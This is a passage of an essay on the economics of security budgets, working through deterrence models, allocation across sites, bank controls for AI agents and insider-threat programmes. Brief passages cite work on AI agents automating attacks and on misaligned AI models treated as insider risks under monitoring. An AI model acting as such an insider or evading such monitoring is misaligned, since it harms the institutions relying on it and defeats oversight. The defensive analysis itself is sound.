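He goes on adding attempts until the next one would add less to his expected gain than it costs. If s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), even the first attempt isn't worth making and he does nothing. When the prize is large compared with the cost of an attempt, this threshold is close to c/G, the point at which a single attempt breaks even. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings s down to the threshold the price of deterrence. Above the threshold, the chance of a breach after the attacker has chosen his effort is:

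1 − c / (G × −ln(1 − s))

Ebel and Mitra's example uses the same numbers as the firm above, with a vulnerability of 0.75, a loss of 10, and α and β both 1. The attacker gains 10 from a breach, and each attempt costs him 1. In their plot, his effort peaks at about 3.68 attempts when the defender spends 2.15, and reaches zero when she spends 6.88. The other figures in the table are calculated from their equations.

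| Defender's spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 (Gordon and Loeb's best) | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 2.15 (attacker's effort peaks) | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.47 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.85 |
| 6 | 11% | 1.1 | 12% | 7.18 |
| 6.88 (price of deterrence) | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.88 |

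As the defender spends more, the attacker's effort rises at first because he needs more tries to get the same result. With no new protection, each attempt works three times in four, so after two tries he is probably in and a third would mostly waste his money. When the defender spends 1.74, each attempt works only about one time in four, and it pays the attacker to make nearly twice as many. The overall chance of a breach therefore falls only from 93% to 69%. Once the odds get bad enough, extra attempts no longer pay for themselves and he cuts back. Ebel and Mitra compare this to an arms race in which one side eventually can't afford to keep up. They tentatively suggest the end of the Cold War as an example, though their curve is hardly evidence for that.

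A defender who follows Gordon and Loeb's formula expects a total cost of 4.48 but ends up with 8.61. Her cheapest option is to deter every attack, which costs 6.88, about a fifth less. That is 92% of the expected loss of 7.5 that the formula starts from, while the formula caps spending at 37%. Some of that gap arises because 7.5 is the loss from a single attempt. But even if she started from 9.28, the loss she would suffer against this attacker with no new spending, the cap would allow her only 3.41.

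The rule fails here even though Gordon and Loeb's formula for S is still log-convex, because the defender cares about the chance of a breach after the attacker has responded. That chance falls to exactly zero when she spends 6.88, because he then gives up. Spending can therefore remove the threat completely, as in Willemson's examples, and as she approaches 6.88, each further dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk.

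The exact amount needed to deter the attacker depends on details that no real defender would know precisely. For example, Ebel and Mitra let the attacker make fractions of an attempt. If he could make only whole ones, spending 6.5 would be enough to deter him. Their assumption that attempts are independent matters more. An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on the next try, so he may keep going at a level of defence that would deter the attacker in their model. But if the same attempt always gives the same result, repeating it gains him nothing, and he may give up sooner.

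### When attempts cost almost nothing

The price of deterrence depends on what an attempt costs the attacker. As attempts get cheaper, he will accept worse odds, so the defender has to push s lower to stop him. Gordon and Loeb assume that no finite spending brings s to zero, so the price of deterrence rises without limit as the cost of an attempt approaches zero. The table uses the same example and varies only the cost of an attempt (arithmetic).

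| Cost of one attempt | Price of deterrence | Defender's best spending | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 0 | 9.64 |
| 0.1 | 74.4 | 0 | 9.93 |
| 0.01 | 749 | 0 | 9.99 |

Halving the cost of an attempt roughly doubles the price of deterrence. By the third row, that price is higher than the loss of 10, so the defender won't pay it. Spending less doesn't help her either, because the attacker makes up for it with more attempts. Her best choice is to spend nothing and accept an almost certain breach. An attacker who can automate his attempts, as an AI agent might, would be near the bottom of the table.

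That bleak result comes partly from assuming that the defender can only lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Real defenders also make attempts more expensive. For example, a website that locks an account after five wrong passwords makes the attacker wait a long time for a sixth guess, even though the password is no harder to guess than before. Willemson noticed in 2006 that Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out spending that raises the attacker's costs, but he couldn't see how to convert the defender's spending into costs for the attacker. When attempts are cheap, raising the attacker's costs may well be the better use of the money.

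Ebel and Mitra sort the defender's best choices into "all in" (paying the full price of deterrence), "some" and "none". A slight change in vulnerability can move the best choice from one to another. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker $70,000, and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. By calculation from their equations, a defender with a vulnerability of 0.64 should spend about $93,800 and deter every attack, while one with a vulnerability of 0.66 should spend nothing. Nobody can estimate a vulnerability that precisely, but the resulting mistake costs little on average, since full deterrence at 0.66 would cost only about $1,400 more than the expected loss from spending nothing. Many firms would pay the extra $1,400 to replace a 95% chance of losing $100,000 with a certain cost.

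Ebel and Mitra assume a defender who is indifferent to risk, as Gordon and Loeb do. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for that reason, and say that their model isn't meant for protecting national assets. Ebel and Mitra's defender also has to know what the attacker stands to gain and what his attempts cost him. They note that each side could profit from spreading false estimates of these figures, and they leave attackers who don't weigh gains against costs for later work. An attacker who wants to do damage whatever it costs him can't be deterred, so the defender can only make his attempts fail.

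### Using the rule to set a budget

*Investing in Cybersecurity (2016)* turns Gordon and Loeb's model into four steps for a firm. The firm values each set of information it holds, estimates each set's chance of a breach, multiplies the two to get the expected loss, and then adds money to each set in $1 million steps for as long as each step cuts the expected loss by at least $1 million. The paper's example is an invented maker of household appliances with sets worth $20 million to $100 million. The set with the largest expected loss, $80 million, gets $3 million, while another with an expected loss of $60 million gets $4 million, because the example assumes that spending works fastest where the vulnerability is highest. By my arithmetic, the spending on each set is between 4% and 25% of its expected loss. This fits the 37% rule, but the fit was almost guaranteed because all the curves in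 the example are log-convex.

Few firms can look up such curves for their own spending. The widely used cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that organisations weigh costs against benefits but doesn't explain how, according to *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model*. *A Risk-First Approach to Setting an Information Security Budget*, published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information systems, describes current budgeting as often a matter of investing in many measures. In a case study, *Cybersecurity Economics* finds the best level of spending for an international financial organisation by running simulations on its past incidents, though records of past attacks can mislead in the way Brown and Cox described. Gordon and Loeb asked in 2002 for studies of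 whether firms spend as their model recommends. Budgets driven by compliance, which may stop growing once auditors are satisfied, don't follow from the model.

Later versions of the model allow for firms that dislike risk, the choice of when to invest, and protection that goes out of date. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model cyberattacks that come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a flaw in common software. Each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, protection loses value as technology moves on, and the firm can adjust its spending as attacks occur. In their simulations, this flexible policy does better than a fixed budget. But attacks in the model depend only on earlier attacks, so a firm that doubled its protection would face just as many.

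Gordon and Loeb returned to the subject in 2026 with their colleague Lei Zhou. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), from Maryland Smith, their university's business school, reports that they recommend the 37% ceiling at a time when AI has made attacks more frequent and more damaging. They acknowledge that prevented attacks leave no visible savings and that breach probabilities are extremely uncertain. They also accept that the model is static, but say firms can keep updating its inputs as threats change.

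Updating helps when attacks become more common for reasons unrelated to the firm's defences, but it works less well when the attacker is responding to those defences. Suppose the defender in Ebel and Mitra's example counts the attempts against her each year, assumes next year's number will be the same, and chooses her best spending accordingly. She starts by spending 1.74, sees 3.6 attempts and raises her spending to about 2.96. The attacker then makes slightly fewer attempts, and she settles at about 2.94 (arithmetic). Her estimate of the number of attempts is now correct every year, but she still suffers a breach 53% of the time, at a total cost of about 8.2. She could have stopped the attacks for 6.88, but she can't learn this from her records because she has never spent enough to see the attacker give up.

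## Should a limited budget be concentrated or spread?

A defender who can't afford deterrence still has to divide her budget among the sites that need protecting. In Brown and Cox's two-target example, half the budget bought most of the protection that the full budget could buy. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, assumed instead that each dollar spent at a site removes as much damage as the one before. They found that a defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good if she faces chance, but spread it to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites if she faces a strategic opponent. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a proportional share.

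### Three sites and six units of money

An invented example shows how the two answers differ. A company owns a port, a refinery and a warehouse. A strike would do 10 units of damage at the port, 8 at the refinery and 5 at the warehouse. The company has six units of money, and each unit of money spent on a site reduces the damage from a strike there by one unit.

Suppose the danger is a storm that will hit one of the three sites: the port with probability 0.2, the refinery with 0.5 or the warehouse with 0.3. A unit of money spent at the refinery cuts the expected loss by 0.5, compared with 0.3 at the warehouse and 0.2 at the port. The sixth unit spent at the refinery cuts the loss by as much as the first, so all six should go there. The expected loss is then 4.5 (0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5).

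Now suppose the danger is an attacker who can see the defences and strikes wherever he can do the most damage. Spending all six units at the refinery gains the company nothing, because he will attack the port and do 10 units of damage. Spending helps only if it lowers the largest damage he can still do. The first two units should therefore go to the port, which lowers the possible damage there to 8, the same as at the refinery. The company should split the other four equally between the two sites, because he would strike whichever one he could damage more. This lowers the possible damage at both to 6, and the warehouse needs no spending because an attack there would do only 5.

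| How the company spends the money | Port | Refinery | Warehouse | Expected loss from a storm | Loss to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| All on the refinery | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Levelling down the worst sites | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5.7 | 6 |
| In proportion to possible damage | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Same money for the port, the rest on the refinery | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

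The company can do better than proportional shares with the same money. If it moves the warehouse's 1.3 units to the refinery, an attacker still does 7.4 in damage at the port, but the expected loss from a storm falls from 5.5 to 5.3. The attacker would not have struck the warehouse anyway, and money spent against storms does more good at the refinery.

### How likely does an attacker have to be?

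The company may not know which danger it faces. Let p be the probability that the next strike comes from the attacker and not from a storm. If the company concentrates on the refinery, its expected loss is 4.5(1 − p) + 10p. If it levels, its expected loss is 5.7(1 − p) + 6p. Levelling costs an extra 1.2 when a storm comes and saves 4 when the attacker comes, so it is better if:

4p > 1.2(1 − p)

This gives p > 1.2/5.2, so the budget that hedges against an attacker beats the one that doesn't when p is above about 23%.

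In this example, the company gains nothing by compromising. Each unit it moves from the refinery to the port raises the expected loss from a storm by 0.3 and cuts the expected loss from an attack by 1, so if the first unit is worth moving, so are the next three. The company should move nothing if the probability of facing an attacker rather than a storm is below 23%, and should level completely if it is above that.

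The 23% is a share of all strikes, so whether attacks reach it depends on how common storms are. If natural damage is a hundred times as frequent as malicious damage, as it may well be for many organisations, p is about 1% and the company should concentrate. The break-even probability itself depends on how often storms hit the refinery rather than the port. If they hit both equally often, levelling would cost nothing extra and the company should do it however unlikely an attacker is. If they always hit the refinery, the break-even probability would rise to 50%.

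Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made the same comparison with data on 47 American urban areas. Their budget was $675 million, the amount the Department of Homeland Security granted those areas in 2004. They valued each area by its expected property loss, from $413 million for New York and $115 million for Chicago down to $0.2 million for Fresno. Spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, with diminishing returns, and in one of their cases it takes about $69 million to halve that chance in one city. The strategic attacker strikes wherever the expected loss is greatest. The non-strategic attacker ignores the defences and is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago.

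| How the $675 million is divided | Loss to a strategic attacker ($ million) | Loss to a non-strategic attacker ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 2004 grants (arithmetic) | 258 | 170 |
| In proportion to expected property loss (arithmetic) | 43 | 28 |
| Best against the non-strategic attacker | 57 | 7.5 |
| Best against the strategic attacker | 20.9 | 20.9 |

The best budget against a non-strategic attacker gives about $400 million to New York, $273 million to Chicago and nothing to San Francisco, where a strategic attacker would then do $57 million of damage. The best budget against a strategic attacker reduces the loss from an attack to the same level in each of the six most valuable areas. Its loss is $20.9 million whoever attacks, so it is the better choice if the chance of a strategic attacker is above 27%, which matches the paper's figure. This break-even probability never exceeded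 27% across the twelve combinations of assumptions that Shan and Zhuang plotted. It reached about 42% when they varied the budget up to $2 billion, and they acknowledge that it can exceed 50% in extreme cases.

Even proportional shares lose more than the levelled budget against both attackers here. The actual grants do far worse, because New York accounted for 52% of the expected property loss but received 7% of the money. This comparison isn't quite fair to the grants, because they pay for only part of a city's defences and property loss leaves out deaths.

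Levelling needn't mean spreading the money widely, since only six of the 47 areas get anything here. If each dollar did five times as much to protect a city, 25 areas would get money, and if it did a hundred times as much, all 47 would.

Shan and Zhuang also looked for the best budget when the defender knows the probability that the attacker is strategic. When that probability is 50%, the expected loss is $20.5 million with this budget and $20.9 million with the budget that assumes the attacker is certainly strategic. Knowing the exact probability therefore helps little in this case. But the defender in the model also knows where a non-strategic attacker is likely to strike, which a real defender would have to find out.

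### When the attacker adjusts his effort

Both calculations let the attacker choose a site but not his level of effort. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) lets him choose how much effort to put into each of several sites at once, while the defender must also pay for protection against natural disasters. As in Ebel and Mitra's later model, more defence can make him try harder or give up. The new question is how his response affects the way she divides her budget.

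In one of their examples, the chance that an attack damages a site is:

a / [10(a + d + c)]

Here a is the attacker's effort, which costs him 1 per unit, d is the defender's spending against attack, and c is the site's existing security. Suppose c is 1. If the site is worth 10 or less to the attacker, he never attacks it, so the defender should spend nothing there on stopping him. If it is worth between 10 and 40, each unit of defence reduces his effort until he gives up. If it is worth more than 40, the first units of defence make him try harder.

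If a site is worth 500 to the attacker, spending 11.5 units on defence roughly doubles the attacker's effort, from 6.1 to 12.5 (calculated). The chance of damage falls from 8.6% to 5.0%. A planner who assumed the attacker's effort would stay the same would have expected it to fall to 3.3%, and might have moved money from flood defences as a result. The defender would have to spend 49 units to deter the attacker completely.

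Zhuang and Bier knew of only one earlier rigorous model for dividing money between terrorism and natural disasters when the attacker chooses his effort, an exploratory analysis by Powell (2007). They reached a similar rule for a defender who moves first. If she spends on both dangers, the last dollar spent on each should do her equal good. Unlike in ordinary budgeting, the good done by the dollar against attack includes the effect of the attacker's response.

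Adding a second site can shift a defender's spending on the first from attack to natural disasters. In another of their examples, a defender with one site spends 1 unit protecting it from attack and nothing on natural disasters. She then acquires a second site, which she values somewhat less than the first but the attacker values thirty times as much. He directs all his effort at the new site, and she now spends 0.5 protecting it from attack and 0.4 protecting the old one from natural disasters. Her spending on the old site changes only because the attacker now has a more attractive target.

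### Leaving a site open

So far the defender has known what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005) describes a model, later published as Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), that drops this assumption. An attacker sees how well each of two sites is defended and strikes the one where his chance of success, multiplied by the value he puts on success, is greater. The defender knows what she would lose at each site but has only a probability distribution over the attacker's values. For example, he may prefer a famous building to a site where he would do more harm.

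When the sites differ widely in value and the budget is tight, this defender can be right to leave one site completely open, even if an attack there is certain to succeed. Uncertainty about what the attacker wants is a reason to hedge, but not always a strong enough one.

A defender can also protect a site too well. Suppose a firm would lose 100 from a successful attack on its headquarters and 20 from one on a branch, and an attack on the headquarters has a 50% chance of success whatever the firm does. The firm thinks the attacker is equally likely to value success at the headquarters half as much as success at the branch, the same, or twice as much. If the firm protects the branch so well that an attack there has only a 10% chance of success, the attacker always chooses the headquarters, and the expected loss is 50. If an attack on the branch has a 60% chance of success, he chooses the headquarters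 only when he values it twice as much, and the expected loss is about 25 (one third of 50 plus two thirds of 12). The numbers are invented, but Bier shows that any site can be protected too well relative to the others, even if the extra protection is free.

The branch's staff might see this differently, because Bier's result assumes one defender who cares about both sites. If each site has its own defender, each gains by pushing the attacker towards the other, and both spend more than a single defender would. The attacker's chances fall at each site, but the two defenders together are worse off after counting their spending. Bier applies the same reasoning to a formula that guaranteed every American state 0.75% of federal preparedness grants. Protecting unlikely targets wastes money and can send attackers to places where they would do more harm. She adds that occasional small attacks could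 be a sign that a defence is working.

### Showing the defences

Defences can deflect an attacker only if he can see them. In the model, the defender does at least as well by announcing her defences as by keeping them secret, because she can always announce the ones she would have chosen in secret. She may do better by choosing defences to influence his decision.

Zhuang and Bier find the same advantage when the attacker also chooses his effort. For a site worth 25 to him, with c at 1, visible spending of 1.5 deters him completely. Hidden spending can reduce his effort in this model but can't bring it to zero unless he had no interest in the site to begin with. If the defender expected no attack, she would save her money, and he would know that and attack.

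Bier allows that secrecy can help in some cases. An air marshal can't guard half a flight, for example, so an airline that can't put one on every plane does better to hide which planes have them. Secrecy can also help if the attacker doesn't know which site is valuable and would treat heavy protection as a clue, or if he enjoys beating strong defences, as some hackers do. A defender who has put her money in the wrong places also has good reason to hide how she spent it.

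### Detecting attacks or preventing them

A defender must also choose whether to concentrate or spread spending across kinds of defence at a single site. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, studies this choice for banks that use AI agents, which are AI models that take actions such as moving money. A bank can divide its budget between prevention and detection. Prevention means removing an agent's ability to do something catastrophic, for example by withholding the authority to make a large payment. Detection means spotting an attack and reacting to it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that once the attacker is capable enough, the defender should spend nothing on detection.

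Their defender has a budget B and spends D of it on detection and the rest on prevention. The total risk is:

b × e^(−D) + λ(1 + δD) × e^(−2(B − D))

The left-hand part is harm that the bank can reverse, such as a payment it can recall. It starts at b, and detection reduces it. The right-hand part is irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability λ. Prevention reduces it twice over, because it makes the attack less likely to work and also less attractive to attempt. Detection increases it, by an amount that depends on δ, because the attacker moves his effort away from the actions that detection would catch. The best detection budget is zero when:

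λ ≥ b × e^(2B) / (2 + δ)

With B, b and δ all equal to 1, the threshold is about 2.46. Against an attacker with a capability of 1, which is below the threshold, the defender should spend about a quarter of the budget on detection (my calculation). Against an attacker at 1.5 times the threshold, spending everything on prevention leaves a risk of 1.50, while an even split leaves 2.65.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that irreversible damage is complete before anyone can react, so detection can't stop any of it. The attacker's change of tactics matters less. If δ were zero, so that detection didn't push him towards irreversible attacks, the threshold would rise only to 3.69 (arithmetic). If detection could also stop some irreversible harm, the threshold would rise further, but it would still exist unless detection worked better against that harm than prevention does.

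How capable an attacker must be before the defender should give up on detection also depends on the budget. If the defender's budget doubles to 2, the calculated threshold rises to about 18, so a richer defender should keep paying for detection against some attackers who would make a poorer one give it up. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the formula and haven't fitted them to any real bank.

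They derive the change of tactics by assuming that an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable attacks. In their example, four units of detection raise the harm from undetectable, irreversible attacks from 0.15 to 0.40, but cut the harm from detectable attacks from about 0.93 to almost nothing (calculated). Detection is still worth funding in this example unless a unit of irreversible harm is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a unit of harm from detectable attacks. An attacker who could reduce their total effort might respond to better detection by attacking less, instead of moving all of that effort to undetectable attacks.

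The formula leaves out the value of what a bank learns from detection. A bank that never looks for attacks may not learn which abilities to remove from its agents. That seems a good reason to keep some detection even above the threshold, although the model doesn't determine how much.

### When spreading is the wrong choice

Levelling is a defence against an attacker who can strike anywhere. Suppose the company's attacker cannot reach the port. If the company levels its budget, it spends four of its six units there, and he does 6 units of damage at the refinery. If it puts everything into the refinery, he goes to the warehouse and does 5. Concentrating is then better against both the storm and the attacker. But the company has to be fairly sure that he cannot reach the port, because if he can, he will do 10 units of damage there.

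An attacker with fixed and known preferences is also easier to defend against. If he wants to hit only the refinery, spending all six units there cuts the damage to 2, compared with 6 under levelling. Bier gives the example of a country with both mosques and synagogues and an attacker who is much more likely to strike a synagogue, where the best policy will often be to defend only the synagogues. But an attacker's past choices may reflect convenience more than preference. She points out that if a costly technology made every 100-storey building invulnerable, attackers might turn to 99-storey buildings.

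Some defences do nothing until the defender has spent a minimum amount, such as a fence that has to go all the way round. Suppose the first three units spent at any site have no effect. The levelled budget then reduces damage by 1 unit at the port and not at all at the refinery, so the attacker does 9. Spending six units at the port would have reduced damage there by 3, and the attacker would have done 8 at the refinery. Levelling also gives a higher expected loss from the storm, 7.3 compared with 6.0 for spending everything on the refinery. Zhuang and Bier assume that each unit of defence does less than the one before, and they accept that this needn't hold where there is a minimum.

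A budget can also be too small for the number of sites. If the company had a hundred sites, each with 10 units of damage at stake, dividing six units equally would reduce the damage from an attack from 10 to 9.94. Bier finds that when a defender can't tell which of several similar sites the attacker prefers, and could spend the money on something else, she should defend none of them once there are enough sites. She would do better to make attacks harder to carry out, for example through intelligence that helps the authorities intercept them. Zhuang and Bier add that hardening sites becomes less cost-effective as their number grows, which makes protection from natural disasters a better investment by comparison.

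Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, propose estimating a system's defensibility before spending anything to protect it. Defensibility is the share of the system's value that a given defence budget would save from a given attack. They observe that a highly vulnerable system may still not be worth hardening. Bier's earlier work found that protecting even a significant percentage of an electricity system might do little to reduce the power lost to an intelligent attack, since the attacker could strike the unprotected parts. Where defensibility is low, Bier and Gutfraind suggest spending on deterrence or emergency response instead.

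## How do organisations budget for insiders who already have access?

Hardening a refinery does little to protect it from an employee whose pass opens the gate. An insider is anyone with authorised access who could use it to do harm, whether knowingly, like a spy, or unknowingly, like a careless clerk. Bunn and Sagan (2014), two specialists in nuclear security, report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders or people with inside help committed every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They suspect the same of the unexplained thefts, because nobody noticed that the material was missing.

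### Why an insider is harder to stop

Insiders see every day how a site's defences operate, which outside attackers have to work out. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to check whether anyone was investigating him. He changed how he contacted the Russians whenever he thought the FBI was getting close, and avoided job moves that would have required a lie-detector test.

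When Bunn visited a nuclear institute in Russia in the mid-2000s, people using the vault had to pass two radiation detectors, a sensitive American one and a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays the staff switched off the American detector, because work on medical isotopes next door kept setting it off. The American detector ran 80% of a five-day week, but a thief who knew the routine would choose Thursday and avoid it. An employee is more likely than a stranger to be the patient attacker Brown and Cox describe, who waits for a day when the odds are good.

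Harmful acts by insiders can also look like ordinary work. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The political scientist Amy Zegart described the missed warnings in *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Almost a year before the shooting, the FBI had found Hasan emailing Anwar al-Awlaki, a senior al-Qaeda cleric, to ask whether a Muslim soldier who killed his comrades would be a martyr. A Defense Department investigator spent four hours on the case, checked only databases, and decided that the messages were part of Hasan's research.

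Investigators in an insider programme have to check many people to find very few real threats, so a four-hour check may be less negligent than it seems. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), Sagan called insider threats "low-probability, high-consequence events". Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 employees intend harm, and that a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 1% of everybody else. It flags 9 real threats and about 1,000 innocent people. Checking each of them for four hours would take about 4,000 hours, or a year's work for two investigators. Spending a full week on each would take twenty investigators a year. If the ten learn what sets off the system, it may flag none of them, but the investigators will still have about 1,000 innocent people to check.

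### What American agencies must fund

In October 2011, after a series of insider cases, President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13587, which applies to every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks. Each agency head must appoint a senior official, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess every year whether the agency complies. A task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote the minimum standards, which the White House issued in November 2012 along with a national policy.

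The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contain the order and the policy. Agencies had 180 days to set up a programme with four main parts:

- monitoring what people do on classified networks
- evaluating personnel security information
- training employees to recognise and report insider threats
- bringing the information together for central analysis and response

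Insider-threat programme staff get access to "all relevant databases and files", according to beSpacific's *National Insider Threat Policy*. In *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency told private companies that requirements for them were pending.

Obama's order sets no budget. Spending is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and under the policy a senior official in each agency recommends the amount. Agency heads must report each year on whether they comply, but the order doesn't require them to report what compliance costs or how much harm it prevented. An agency could therefore meet every requirement without making the cost-benefit comparison that Gordon and Loeb recommend. The benefits are also hard to measure. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, the programme was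 "likely responsible" for stopping Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who planned a mass killing, but one probable success is little evidence of the programme's overall benefit.

Agencies divide their work on insider risk into several kinds. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that the government extend its insider programmes to AI models, lists the main ones for people. Officials judge applicants for clearance against common guidelines, keep vetting those they clear, monitor their activity on classified networks and step in when someone seems to be heading towards causing harm.

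Vetting before hiring is the most familiar of these measures, and Bunn and Sagan think managers trust it far too much. Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy inside the CIA, passed his lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Because a background check is what Sagan calls a "snapshot", there is good reason to spend some of the vetting budget on rechecking people who already have clearance.

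Continuous evaluation depends largely on colleagues who report what they see and managers who act on it. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97% had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand and the organisation had done nothing. In 92% of the cases, the sabotage followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion. The study covered only people who committed sabotage, so we can't tell from it how many employees who worry their colleagues never do any harm. But it suggests that some organisations would gain more from acting on the reports they already get than from buying more monitoring. Bunn and Sagan add that dealing with grievances, through a complaints process that people trust or by reining in bullying bosses, is neither very difficult nor expensive.

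Hasan's case shows why managers may not act on warnings. Colleagues had reported him, and two had called him a ticking time bomb. But the army was short of psychiatrists, and removing an officer took a lot of work. Commanders recorded their worries in local files, which the army threw away when an officer moved to another base. Zegart's account suggests that the army had plenty of warnings, and that more money for detection would have helped less than giving somebody the time and authority to respond.

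### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators decide how much protection a site needs by writing a design basis threat, a description of the attacker the site must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers and what they can do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains why a guard budget needs one. Guards who would easily beat three attackers may lose badly to ten, so a site whose only goal is to be secure can always find a reason to hire more. Once the regulator has specified the attacker, the operator can use computer models and mock attacks to work out what it would take to defeat them, and can stop spending there.

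In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat for commercial power plants, and the Department of Energy regulates its own sites. Nuclear weapons facilities must be ready for a larger attack than power plants, and some lower-risk sites have no design basis threat. Bunn calls setting one "inevitably a political process", because it determines both what operators must pay and how much risk the public must accept. A nuclear operator stops spending when the regulator is satisfied, unlike Ebel and Mitra's defender, who stops when the attacker gives up.

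Regulators and designers usually plan for insiders by assuming that one employee will help the attackers. Many nuclear security systems assume no more than one, according to Bunn and Sagan. When Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most thought a single insider was highly credible, but none thought a conspiracy of several insiders was. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

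A site can therefore meet its requirement and still be open to a larger group, or to a method its designers never considered. In April 2003 the commission raised the threat that power plants must defend against. The details are classified, but Bunn reports that the new assumed attacking force was said to be far smaller than the four teams of four or five men who carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks. The requirement may also leave out some kinds of damage. An older article in Los Alamos Science explains that power plant security aimed to prevent a release of radioactive material, so an intruder could still damage equipment and interrupt operation.

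Bunn and Sagan also see a danger in treating the requirement as a checklist. Many managers come from engineering and nuclear safety, where the hazards don't react to defences. They may assume that a system that stopped the specified attacker on the expected routes will keep working, but an insider is well placed to notice other routes.

### When another guard makes things worse

After September 2001, officials and experts in the United States called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He compared guards to aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but each added engine is also one more that can catch fire and bring the plane down, however well the others are running.

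Guards added for protection can themselves become a threat. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, officials added guards at her residence. Two of her guards, one new and the other her long-standing favourite, then conspired to kill her. The favourite might have killed her anyway, so the case doesn't show that the extra guards raised the danger overall. But guards do commit a large share of insider thefts. In one database, they were responsible for 41% of those at guarded non-nuclear sites.

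An invented example shows where the harm begins. Outsiders attack 10% of 100,000 similar sites each year. Each guard on duty has an independent 50% chance of stopping an attack. One guard in 1,000 is disloyal and commits one theft a year without help.

| Guards at each site | Thefts by outsiders | Thefts by guards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 4 | 625 | 400 | 1,025 |
| 6 | 156 | 600 | 756 |
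| 7 | 78 | 700 | 778 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Adding a seventh guard at each site prevents 78 thefts by outsiders but leads to 100 by guards, so the sites should stop at six. Even if better vetting meant that only one guard in 10,000 was disloyal, the best number would rise only to nine, because each extra guard stops half as many outsiders as the one before. The best number in practice may be even smaller. Down To Earth's *Danger in numbers* reports that researchers at Middlesex University put the best number of bodyguards as low as two or three in some cases, partly because guards may accidentally hurt the person they protect.

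Sagan also argued that guards do less when there are other guards, which he called social shirking. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who had to confirm the identity of some helicopters independently. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and said only that there were two, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The design researcher Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, recalls that NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody found the fault.

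Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard alone is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. In his reply, Bunn kept the 75% but had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness proportionally, by either 15% or 5%. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, calculated from their assumptions.

| Guards | Each new guard takes off 15 points (Sagan) | Each new guard takes off 15% (Bunn) | Each new guard takes off 5% (Bunn) |
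|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

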